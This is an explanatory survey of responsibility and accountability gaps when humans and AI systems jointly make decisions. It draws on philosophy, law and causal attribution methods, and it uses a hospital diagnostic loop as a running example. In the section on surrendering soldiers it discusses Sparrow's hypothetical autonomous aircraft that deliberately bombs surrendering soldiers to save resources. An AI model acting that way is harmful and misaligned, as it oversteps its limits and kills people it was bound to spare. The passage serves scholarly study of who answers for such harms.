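# Accountability gaps in mixed human-AI decision systems: when responsibility can and cannot be assigned

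## What it takes to hold someone responsible

In a mixed decision system, at least one human and one AI system both influence an outcome. Hospitals, courts, banks and employers run such systems. An accountability gap arises when a decision made this way harms someone and nobody can properly answer for the harm. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s over whether anyone can be held responsible in such cases, and lawyers argue over who should pay. Some researchers have recently tried to prove mathematically that past a certain point no acceptable division of responsibility exists. All of these arguments draw on ideas about responsibility that are much older than AI.

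### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital runs two AI systems. A diagnostic model ranks possible illnesses from a patient's scans and test results, and a treatment recommender uses that ranking to propose a drug. A physician accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and the diagnostic model uses that response to revise its ranking. For one patient, the model ranks pneumonia above a blood clot in the lung, the recommender proposes an antibiotic, and the physician accepts. The model treats the acceptance as evidence for pneumonia and moves the clot further down the list. When the patient gets worse, the recommender proposes a stronger antibiotic. The physician accepts again, and the patient dies of the clot.

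The outline of this system comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a mathematical study of when responsibility can be divided in full among humans and AI systems. They describe such systems with an interaction graph, a diagram with one node per participant and an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. Here one arrow runs from the diagnostic model to the treatment recommender, another from the recommender to the physician, and a third from the physician back to the diagnostic model. Anyone who follows the arrows ends up where they started. A closed loop of this kind, passing through at least one human and one AI system, is a mixed cycle. (Tibebu and Shemtaga's own version has more physicians and a further AI system that allocates resources. That system and the treatment recommender influence each other, but their loop contains no human and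 so is not a mixed cycle.)

Without the arrow from the physician to the diagnostic model, the loop becomes a chain. A system like this, with no mixed cycles, is called a feedforward system. The physician still reviews every proposal, but the second ranking would have depended only on the patient's worsening condition, whereas in the loop it also depended partly on the physician's earlier decision. A chain is also easier to investigate, because an investigator can check what each participant received and passed on, one at a time. In the loop, what the physician received depends on what the physician had already sent. The hospital could still retrain the model every month on its physicians' decisions without creating a loop, because a loop exists only if the AI reacts to the review within the same decision. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that a feedforward system always permits a full division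 of responsibility, while a mixed cycle permits one only if its AI systems are not too autonomous.

The graph of the hospital has nodes only for physicians and AI systems. It omits the hospital itself, which connected the parts, and the company that developed the models, though a bereaved family would probably ask about both.

### Causal contribution, control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, been able to know the possible consequences, and been free to act differently. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson groups similar conditions into two criteria. In his account, a person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and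 did not result from ignorance or compulsion, the two excuses that Aristotle recognised.

Causal contribution is the easiest condition to meet. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, require only that an actor be one of the causes, not necessarily the sole or most important one. The physician approved the drug, the hospital fed the physician's responses into the model, and the developer trained it, so all three meet the condition. But meeting it does little to establish responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the case of a laboratory scientist who gets a fly in the eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few would blame her. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, the moral judgment would change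 completely, even though her causal role would be nearly the same.

The three begin to differ on control. Nobody forced the physician to accept the antibiotic, but how real the choice was depends on factors such as how many minutes the physician had for each case and whether another scan was available. Porter and colleagues argue that it is unfair to give someone a task that is unfeasible in practice, such as taking over safely from an autonomous car in under ten seconds. Thompson is less forgiving of officials who plead that they had no choice, arguing that they usually mean they did not choose the range of options, and that they remain responsible for what they picked from it. On this view, the physician is responsible for not ordering the scan, if the physician could have ordered one.

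The hospital could do nothing at the moment the physician clicked "accept", but it had a great deal of control earlier, when it set the staffing levels and connected the two systems in a loop. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that earlier control counts, using the example of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the wheel during the seizure but is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk. The developer controlled the design and the training data, but perhaps not how the hospital connected the two systems.

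Knowledge is the hardest of the three to judge. The physician knew that antibiotics do not dissolve clots, but may well not have known that accepting the first proposal would push the clot down the list. Ignorance excuses people only when they are not at fault for being ignorant. Thompson's standard, which suits the hospital, is that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, so long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A hospital that builds a loop should know that it can amplify an early error. For the developer, much depends on what it told its customers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that companies release general-purpose models that others put to specific uses, and that if the maker left the intended use vague, it could bear some of the blame for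 a bad fit.

On these facts the hospital satisfies the conditions more clearly than the physician does, although the physician stands closest to the death.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

So far "responsible" has meant roughly "a fit target for blame", but the word has other uses, and an argument about who is responsible can go wrong simply because the parties mean different things by it. Someone is blameworthy if they met the conditions above and failed in a duty. Someone is answerable if it is fair to demand their reasons, whatever those reasons turn out to be. Someone is legally liable if a court may punish them or order them to pay compensation. Someone can also be responsible for preventing future harm, a duty that comes with their role. Porter and colleagues, who adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, show that someone can be responsible in one of these senses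 but not in another.

In the hospital case, answerability, blame and liability can occur separately. The physician is answerable for accepting the antibiotic, but deserves no blame if there were good reasons to accept it, such as symptoms that fitted pneumonia, an ambiguous scan and the drug being the standard one. The developer may be liable without being blameworthy if the country's rules on defective products cover the software and do not require carelessness. If a manager ignored a warning about the loop but every patient happened to recover, the manager would be blameworthy but not liable in negligence, which requires an injury.

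The forward-looking duty is the easiest to assign because it does not depend on finding a culprit. After the death, the hospital can appoint a safety officer who never met the patient and make that person responsible for watching the loop. Thompson calls this prospective design responsibility and wants the overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable. He concedes that these requirements are in tension, because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it. If the overseers later neglect the job, it will be clear whom to blame. But having the duty is not enough for blame, since a physician with a duty to review can review competently and still lose the patient. Porter and colleagues criticise UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for wording that suggests anyone with a role in an AI system's life cycle is always liable according to that role.

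### Accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability more narrowly than the many writers who use it as another word for responsibility. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor is obliged to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and need not occur, but if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because an organisation can publish its records without any particular forum scrutinising them. By this standard, a complete log of the diagnostic model's calculations would help a tribunal, but the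 tribunal would still need someone to question about it.

Either responsibility or accountability can therefore exist without the other. A disciplinary tribunal may summon the physician, hear the explanation and find no fault, in which case the physician was accountable but not blameworthy. The reverse is true of a careless developer that no court or regulator can compel to explain itself. Cooper and colleagues argue that blame for a harm is almost always sufficient reason to make someone the actor in Bovens's sense, though a society may also pick actors for other reasons, such as their ability to pay. The formal literature uses these terms more loosely. Tibebu and Shemtaga speak of accountability, but their model divides responsibility for an outcome and contains no forum.

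### The problem of many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before they used AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) calls this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe responsibility to any of them. Part of the remedy is to reject bad excuses. Suppose the physician pleads that any colleague on the shift would have accepted the same recommendation. Thompson argues that this cannot be a good excuse, because it would excuse each colleague as well, and then no one would be responsible.

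Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility within an organisation. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks the last is the most morally adequate, and medical tribunals treat physicians this way. It also takes the most work, because somebody has to establish who did what.

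The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, retell her argument that the problem arises at four levels. No one person at a company makes all the decisions in developing software; separate groups of engineers write separate parts; each program depends on other programs; and the hardware can fail. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

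Scholars disagree about whether such cases leave some responsibility that belongs to no one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats many hands as a problem of knowledge. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and to what degree. Thompson goes further, arguing that even after we have found every culpable individual and apportioned the blame, the harm can exceed anything they could reasonably answer for, separately or together. Thompson's view assumes that what people answer for should be in proportion to how badly they acted. If a small lapse can make a person responsible for a great harm, as the law of negligence often holds, less responsibility is left without an owner.

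### What an AI participant adds

If a junior doctor proposed the antibiotic and the physician approved it, this would be an ordinary case of several people contributing to a decision, each of whom we could question and perhaps blame. When the AI system makes the proposal instead, it still selects the antibiotic from among the alternatives, but no person does so until the physician sees the proposal. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. The comparison doesn't quite fit present systems, since a bullet does not select anything. Cooper and colleagues allow that an AI system may in some sense make a choice, but they deny that it has the deliberate intention that blame requires.

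Most philosophers think current AI systems cannot be morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some argue that these systems lack intentions or understanding, others that they cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. But Daniel Dennett thought that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible, and John Sullins counts even some modest robots as moral agents of a sort. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite a study by Noh in which laypeople routinely attributed moral agency to AI while denying that it is conscious.

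If most philosophers are right, the blame that might have fallen on the junior doctor must go to a human or institution that meets the conditions, or to no one. The last case is called a responsibility gap, where someone should be responsible for a harmful outcome but no one meets the conditions. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would make such gaps more common.

### Three requirements

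Proving anything about accountability gaps requires an exact definition of a satisfactory assignment of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga treat responsibility for an outcome as a whole that the participants divide into shares. Three of their requirements are the most important. Attributability requires that only those who causally contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it. The foreseeability bound requires that a participant's share not exceed the probability with which that participant could predict the outcome. Completeness requires that the shares add up to one.

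Attributability restates the causal condition, though moral philosophers also use the word for the relation between a person and an action that is truly that person's own. The foreseeability bound is related to the knowledge condition but stricter. Ignorance ordinarily does not excuse a person who should have known better, whereas under the bound a participant who could assign an outcome only a one-in-ten probability can bear at most a tenth of the responsibility for it. There is no separate requirement for control. AI systems as well as people may receive shares of responsibility, which most of the philosophers just mentioned would not accept.

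Completeness requires that, for every outcome in the system, there is someone it is fair to hold responsible. None of the ordinary conditions requires this. They state when it is fair to hold a particular person responsible, and they allow that sometimes there is no such person, as when lightning strikes or the scientist gets a fly in her eye.

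## The argument that AI leaves a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which keep learning while in use will cause harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Other philosophers have since extended the argument to war and punishment, and many have rejected it.

### Machines that change after release

Matthias starts from the familiar view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions. It specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is to blame. Sometimes nobody is responsible,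 as when a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. Society then bears the cost.

Now suppose that the vehicle learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to steer. It then falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it collected after landing. Matthias finds the same difficulty in a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Better engineering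 would not have removed the problem, because mistakes are a necessary part of learning by trial and error.

Matthias argues that the obvious remedy, having a person check the machine's decisions, often defeats the purpose of using the machine. His example is a program that detects lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. A hospital with someone able to verify the diagnoses would not need the program. Other machines work too fast, or on too much information, for a supervisor to follow. Matthias also thinks that society will not give up such machines, so it will have to deal with a growing number of harms that nobody controlled.

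Matthias makes two concessions in his footnotes. The manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without an adequate warning, and in the cancer case society as a whole has decided to accept a risky technology for its benefits. People controlled both of those earlier decisions, but Matthias treats responsibility for them as separate from responsibility for the particular error. Much of the later dispute is about whether he was right to do so.

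### Surrendering soldiers

Matthias says little about blaming the machine itself. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers that possibility along with the others. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It made no targeting error, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. We would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the aircraft is autonomous.

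The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience can also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that shells may land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that the same should apply to autonomous weapons if they are merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because the weapons select their own targets, and the more fully they do so, the less fair it is to punish the officer for those choices.

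Sparrow thinks a machine can be punished only if it can suffer. In his view, damaging a robot's parts or docking its wages would count as punishment only if we would owe the robot compensation on discovering that it was innocent. A machine that could be owed such compensation would be a moral person. Its owners would then have to mourn its destruction as they would a soldier's death, but they built it to avoid such deaths.

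Sparrow adds a moral premise missing from Matthias, that fighting a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, because we owe at least that much to our enemies and their relatives. He accepts that accidents will happen, but holds that using a weapon is wrong if it typically kills in ways for which nobody is responsible. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to deserve punishment. The comparison does not clearly help him, because most people would blame a commander who armed children, and would blame that commander more if the children killed civilians.

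Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but that the speed of combat and the vulnerability of communication links will push armies to drop the requirement. He also doubts that approval is always enough. A fighter pilot may fire because an AI system has marked an aircraft on the display as hostile, and if the marking is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The physician who accepts an antibiotic because of a diagnostic model's ranking is in much the same position.

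### The wish to punish someone

Insurance and strict liability can compensate people harmed by robots even when no one is at fault. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) therefore focuses on punishment. He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people punished in proportion to blameworthiness, even when they said they favoured deterrence. As robots cause more harm, he argues, people will look for someone who deserves punishment for it. The robot probably lacks the mental states needed to deserve it, and its makers will seldom have intended the harm or been reckless about it. Any blame they do bear will be spread thinly over a large team and will not match the severity of the harm. People will therefore want more punishment than anyone deserves, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

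A believer in retribution could answer that nothing has gone wrong, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but worries that people who still want a culprit may settle for a scapegoat, or lose confidence in courts that cannot supply one. One response would be to announce in advance that senior managers will answer for their company's robots as commanders do for their troops. That precedent is uncomfortable because, after the Second World War, the United States executed General Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes.

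Da Silva's (2024) literature survey, *Responsibility Gaps*, defines responsibility gaps in general as cases where robust intuitions demand more responsibility than the leading theories allow us to assign. On this definition, some gaps might close because people's intuitions change, even if people assign no more blame than before.

### Four gaps

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher are mostly concerned with blame and punishment. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI can undermine other forms of responsibility too, and for different reasons.

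They call the gap in blame a *culpability gap*. Their example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, the licensing agency and other drivers whose data trained the system all contributed, but none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can no longer explain their decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, because even the developers cannot see how the system reached it.

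A *public accountability gap* affects officials, who owe explanations to a forum such as a parliament or a court. Some American states have used privately built systems to help allocate welfare benefits, and when the systems made mistakes, the contractors could not or would not disclose why. An *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent harm. People who build or use AI may not recognise this duty, like a manager who sincerely believes that her products' effect on users' privacy is not her concern. Or they may recognise it but lack the training or independence to act on it, like soldiers whose superiors press them to use a new weapon in a certain way.

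A remedy for one of these gaps may leave the others open. If the hospital replaced its diagnostic model with one that displayed its reasoning, the physician could explain the diagnosis to the family, but might be no better at foreseeing how the loop would distort it. Punishing the hospital's director would not explain the diagnosis to them. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes a similar point about loans. An applicant turned down by a human adviser can ask for the reasons and then complain to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator, but accountability is much easier to dodge when a computer makes the decision.

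None of the gaps depends on a system learning after release. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before AI, and that complexity and opacity can be enough to create one. Matthias's argument therefore applies to more machines than he supposed, including models that stay fixed after release, but the problem also looks less new.

### Blame for taking the risk

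Critics of Matthias and Sparrow argue that people who deploy autonomous machines can fairly be asked to justify the risk they take, even if they cannot control exactly what the machines do. Someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy road does not control which car it hits, or whether it hits any, but they do control whether the drivers below are in danger, so their lack of further control is no excuse. Similarly, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region cannot determine which targets it will attack, but does control whether people there are exposed to the risk that it may kill them.

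Ignorance is a poor excuse here as well. The officer can know that weapons sometimes strike the wrong people without foreseeing a particular error, and armies test weapons to find out how often they do. The hospital could not know that this patient would die, but it could find out how often the diagnostic model misses blood clots. Thompson holds executives to the same standard.

With this reply, critics can find someone to question in almost every case, but they have more trouble accounting for all of the blame. Suppose human soldiers massacre prisoners against orders. The officer who sent them may deserve some blame for poor training, but most of it belongs to the soldiers. If an autonomous weapon replaces the soldiers, the officer's failing is no worse than before, and the soldiers' share now belongs to no one. A critic could deny that this share exists, since a weapon cannot commit a crime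 and the killing is just a terrible malfunction. Sparrow designed his example to exclude that answer, because his aircraft identifies its victims correctly and bombs them for a reason. But this resemblance to a soldier makes the aircraft less like any weapon that existed when he wrote, and he concedes that existing weapons were still like artillery.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new kinds of participant. People already correct small children without thinking them fully responsible, and demand explanations from companies, which have no minds. But it is hard to know how far to extend the process. Courts in negligence cases often ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo,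 whom Danaher cites, points out that learning systems do things their makers could not have foreseen. If we relaxed the test so that someone could always be held responsible, we would sometimes blame people for what they could not have known, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

### When everyone took reasonable care

The hospital in the running example was at fault because it should have known that its loop could amplify an early error. Suppose instead that it had tested the loop, found that patients did better with it, and monitored it properly. Suppose also that the developer had disclosed how often the model misses clots. The physician had enough time, looked at the scan, and reasonably accepted the antibiotic, but the patient still died of the clot.

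People can no longer be blamed for taking the risk, because it was worth taking. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that there is still no responsibility gap. In their view, the harm may be blameless, and if it is not, designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Simpson and Müller, as summarised by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare such cases to a bridge collapse. Society accepts that nobody is to blame if the engineers took every reasonable precaution and kept the risk to each person as low as was technically feasible.

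Defenders of the gap can reply that the model, unlike the bridge, does something for which we would blame a person. A patient who dies because an inattentive junior doctor overlooked the signs of a clot is a victim of carelessness, but if the model overlooks the same signs, the death is an accident. On a large enough scale, replacing people with machines would turn many wrongs into accidents, even if fewer people died. The critics can accept all of this and ask what is bad about it. The patient is dead in either case, and if the model misses fewer clots than junior doctors do, other patients are alive because of it. But the family no longer has someone who owed them better and must now face them. Whether that is a serious loss is a moral question that more facts about the machine will not settle.

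The comparison with bridges also has a practical weakness. Engineers have long experience of how bridges fail, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that lawyers are still debating how to set a standard of reasonable care for AI, so one cannot assume such a standard to show that there is no gap. They also distrust a standard that experts set for themselves. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on professional opinion, partly because it can reflect the profession's interests.

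Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real deficit is in control. They say a machine should control its behaviour well enough to keep the risk morally acceptable, and that there is a control gap if it doesn't, whoever is to blame. This puts prevention first, which seems right for a hospital deciding whether to switch a system on, but it offers less to a family whose relative died from a morally acceptable risk. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) examines philosophers' definitions of a responsibility gap, argues that the concept itself is defective, and proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

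### Whether a gap does any harm

The philosopher Peter Königs argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps must show both that AI produces them and that they are a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that the second step is unnecessary because a gap is undesirable by definition, just as a calamity must bother somebody. He may be right about the word "gap", but Königs can avoid the word and ask what is bad about a harm for which nobody is responsible.

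One worry about responsibility gaps is that people who can escape blame take less care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear this, and they doubt that compensation payments could adequately replace blame, since a rich company can easily afford them. The fear applies to careless people who can pass for careful ones because the system is too complicated for anyone to tell the difference. That is a serious problem, but strictly speaking it is not a responsibility gap, because someone is to blame even though we cannot find out who. The fear does not apply to a hospital where everyone took reasonable care, because the prospect of blame had already made them careful.

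Danaher's warnings about scapegoats and distrust of the courts are predictions about how people will react, and the evidence he reports is mixed. In an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006), people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. If people are content to blame the robot, doing so may satisfy their wish to punish. Danaher finds this more worrying than reassuring, because a manufacturer that deserves blame could design its robots to draw the blame instead.

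Sparrow also argues that armies would fight worse wars if nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes. Regardless of such consequences, he thinks that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin. This objection is harder to apply to the hospital, which took every precaution for its patients' sake. It is weaker against systems that are meant to help people and sometimes fail than against systems that are meant to harm them.

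### Taking responsibility without fault

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether, when nobody is responsible for a harm, a person could become responsible simply by saying so, much as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it. He rejects the proposal that commanders should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their weapons do. He defends a more modest proposal, in which a person makes themselves answerable after the harm has happened. For example, the director of the careful hospital could explain to the family how the system reached its ranking, apologise, and promise to look for a way to prevent a recurrence, without pretending to have done anything wrong.

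The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals can have a duty to voluntarily take responsibility for what their systems do. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, a good parent apologises and pays, however carefully they brought the child up, because the child's actions are closely tied to the parent's own life. Goetze calls this kind of tie moral entanglement and thinks developers have one with the systems they build. Another reason to take responsibility comes from delegation. A senior surgeon who lets a trainee operate still answers to the patient, because the surgeon can delegate the task but not the duty of care. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since the surgeon can ask the trainee what went wrong and pass the explanation on.

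Volunteering to take responsibility cannot make anyone deserve punishment, so it does not close Danaher's retribution gap. It comes closer to meeting Sparrow's demand that someone accept responsibility for a death or be a person whom we could hold responsible. Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. But everyone may decline to volunteer. The law deals with this by naming someone in advance, such as by making employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work.

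Kiener (2025) argues that many people are usually responsible for the same AI harm, so the challenge is how to deal with an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This fits the original hospital case, in which the hospital, the developer and perhaps the physician all had something to answer for. It fits the version with the careful hospital only if responsibility means answerability, because nobody in that version did anything blameworthy.

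### Gaps worth having

Danaher has come to think that some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher considers choices in which moral demands conflict and every option wrongs someone, as when two patients need the last ventilator. Whoever chooses may carry the burden for years, but nobody would have to if a machine made the choice. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring think that it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, whether or not it weighs on them, and that this gives us some reason to prefer automated decisions even when the choice is not tragic.

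But a machine that allocates ventilators follows some ranking of patients, and a person either chose that ranking or chose to let the machine learn one. The burden of that choice may be lighter for someone who decides about patients in general and never meets the one who dies, but it remains. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) wants the humans who decide when and how to use force to keep the full burden. He does not conclude that they should avoid AI. A commander who refuses a system that could reasonably have spared civilians may also have dirty hands.

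### How much control, and responsible in what sense

Much of the disagreement comes from differing views of what a person must control and know to be responsible. If responsibility for a death requires controlling and foreseeing that particular death, there will be gaps wherever an AI system selects an action its users cannot predict. If it is enough to control a risk and know what kind of harm might follow, gaps will be rare. The second view matches how we treat people who drop bricks from bridges. But it makes people responsible for taking a risk, and when the risk was reasonable, that responsibility may amount to no more than a duty to explain.

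The rest depends on what "responsible" means. Matthias mentions two meanings at the start of his article. In the first, a responsible person should be able to explain their intentions when asked. In the second, a responsible person is someone toward whom resentment, gratitude, censure or praise is appropriate. His argument is much weaker for the first meaning, because somebody can nearly always explain why they built or used the machine, even if they cannot explain what it did. It is stronger for the second, since resentment seems out of place toward people who took every reasonable precaution. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that how much weight to give such attitudes remains one of the key disputed questions, and that philosophers of responsibility were debating it long before anyone applied it to AI.

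Anyone who calculates shares of responsibility has to take a position on these questions. Under Tibebu and Shemtaga's foreseeability bound, a hospital that knowingly exposes its patients to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death could bear at most a thousandth of the responsibility for a resulting death, however bad its reasons for taking the risk. That result fits Matthias's view, but not the view of critics who blame people for the risks they take.

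## Attributability: tracing an outcome to a contributor

An investigator has to establish that a participant contributed to the harm before asking what the participant could have foreseen. Attributability is a yes-or-no question, because its purpose is to exclude participants who had no part in the outcome. Dividing responsibility into shares also requires knowing how much each participant contributed. Lawyers have long-standing tests for whether someone contributed, and game theorists have formulas for how much. Both the tests and the formulas depend on knowing what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

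### Necessary causes and sufficient sets

Under the but-for test, the usual starting point in law, a participant caused a harm if it would not have happened without their conduct. The physician in the hospital example meets this test, because the patient would probably have lived if the physician had ordered another scan. The diagnostic model's ranking was also a but-for cause. A harm can have many such causes, and the test does not rank them.

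The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose a welfare office stops a payment whenever either of two fraud-detection models flags the claimant, and both wrongly flag the same person. Either flag alone would have stopped the payment, so neither was necessary, and by the test neither model contributed.

The legal scholar Richard Wright defended a better test in 1985. On his account, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions. The first flag and the office's rule are together sufficient to stop the payment, but the rule alone is not, so the first flag is a cause. The second flag is a cause for the same reason. A third model that examined the claimant and raised no flag would not be a cause, because it is not a necessary element of any sufficient set.

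Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the NESS test to outcomes that depend partly on chance. A participant is responsible if it belongs to some group whose choices guarantee the outcome, and the choices of the other members alone do not. The errors at the hospital made the patient's death much more likely but not certain, so no group's choices guaranteed it, and nobody is responsible under this definition. Mu and Najib therefore add a measure of the degree of responsibility.

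### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test also treats every member of a majority alike, whether the vote was close or unanimous. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases. A participant's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the participant's act decisive.

Suppose a committee of eleven approves a harmful proposal by 6–5. Each of the six could have defeated it by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote had been 11–0, five other members would have to switch before any one member's vote became decisive, so k would be 5 and each member's degree would be 1/6.

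These degrees add up to 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they don't suit someone who wants shares that add up to one. They do fit the ordinary view that several people can each be fully responsible for the same thing. The measure also allows people to lower their degree of responsibility by adding members to a committee who will vote the same way. A manager who approves a harmful proposal alone has a degree of 1, but if the company adds ten AI agents that vote the same way, the manager's degree falls to 1/6. Thompson's objection to the excuse that any colleague would have done the same also applies here.

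### Dividing a harm with the Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing what a group produces among its members. The method adds participants one at a time and credits each with the amount by which their arrival changes the result. A participant's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order of arrival. When the method is applied to a harm, a participant's arrival represents the change from how it should have acted to how it did act.

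This example uses invented numbers and covers a single pass through the hospital's system, ignoring the loop. The model should have ranked the clot first, the recommender should have warned that the symptoms also fitted a clot, and the physician should have checked the scan. If all three had done so, the patient would still have had a 10% risk of dying. The actual risk was 70%, which leaves 60 percentage points of added risk to divide among the three.

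If only the model errs, the other two catch the mistake and the risk stays at 10%. The risk also stays at 10% whenever the model ranks correctly, because there is no mistake to catch. If the model and the recommender err but the physician is careful, the risk is 22%. If the model and the physician err but the recommender gives its warning, the risk is 40%. Adding the errors in the order model, recommender, physician leaves the risk at 10%, then raises it to 22%, then to 70%, which gives the first row below.

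| Order of arrival | Diagnostic model | Recommender | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, recommender, physician | 0 | 12 | 48 |
| Model, physician, recommender | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Recommender, model, physician | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Recommender, physician, model | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Physician, model, recommender | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Physician, recommender, model | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **27** | **12** | **21** |

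The model's share is 27 of the 60 points, or 45%. The recommender has 20% and the physician 35%.

These figures are less objective than they look. If the investigator counts the two AI systems as one product, the same calculation gives the product 36 points and the physician 24, so the physician's share rises to 40% although nobody behaved differently. The hospital has no share because it is not on the list of participants. The calculation also needs a risk estimate for every possible group of participants, and most of these estimates describe situations that never occurred. That means eight estimates for three participants and more than a million for twenty.

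Mu and Najib use the Shapley value in this way, except that they assume participants who have not yet arrived do whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they collide. If both had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so there would still have been a 12% chance that both failed and collided. The remaining 0.88 is divided between the cars. The first gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash.

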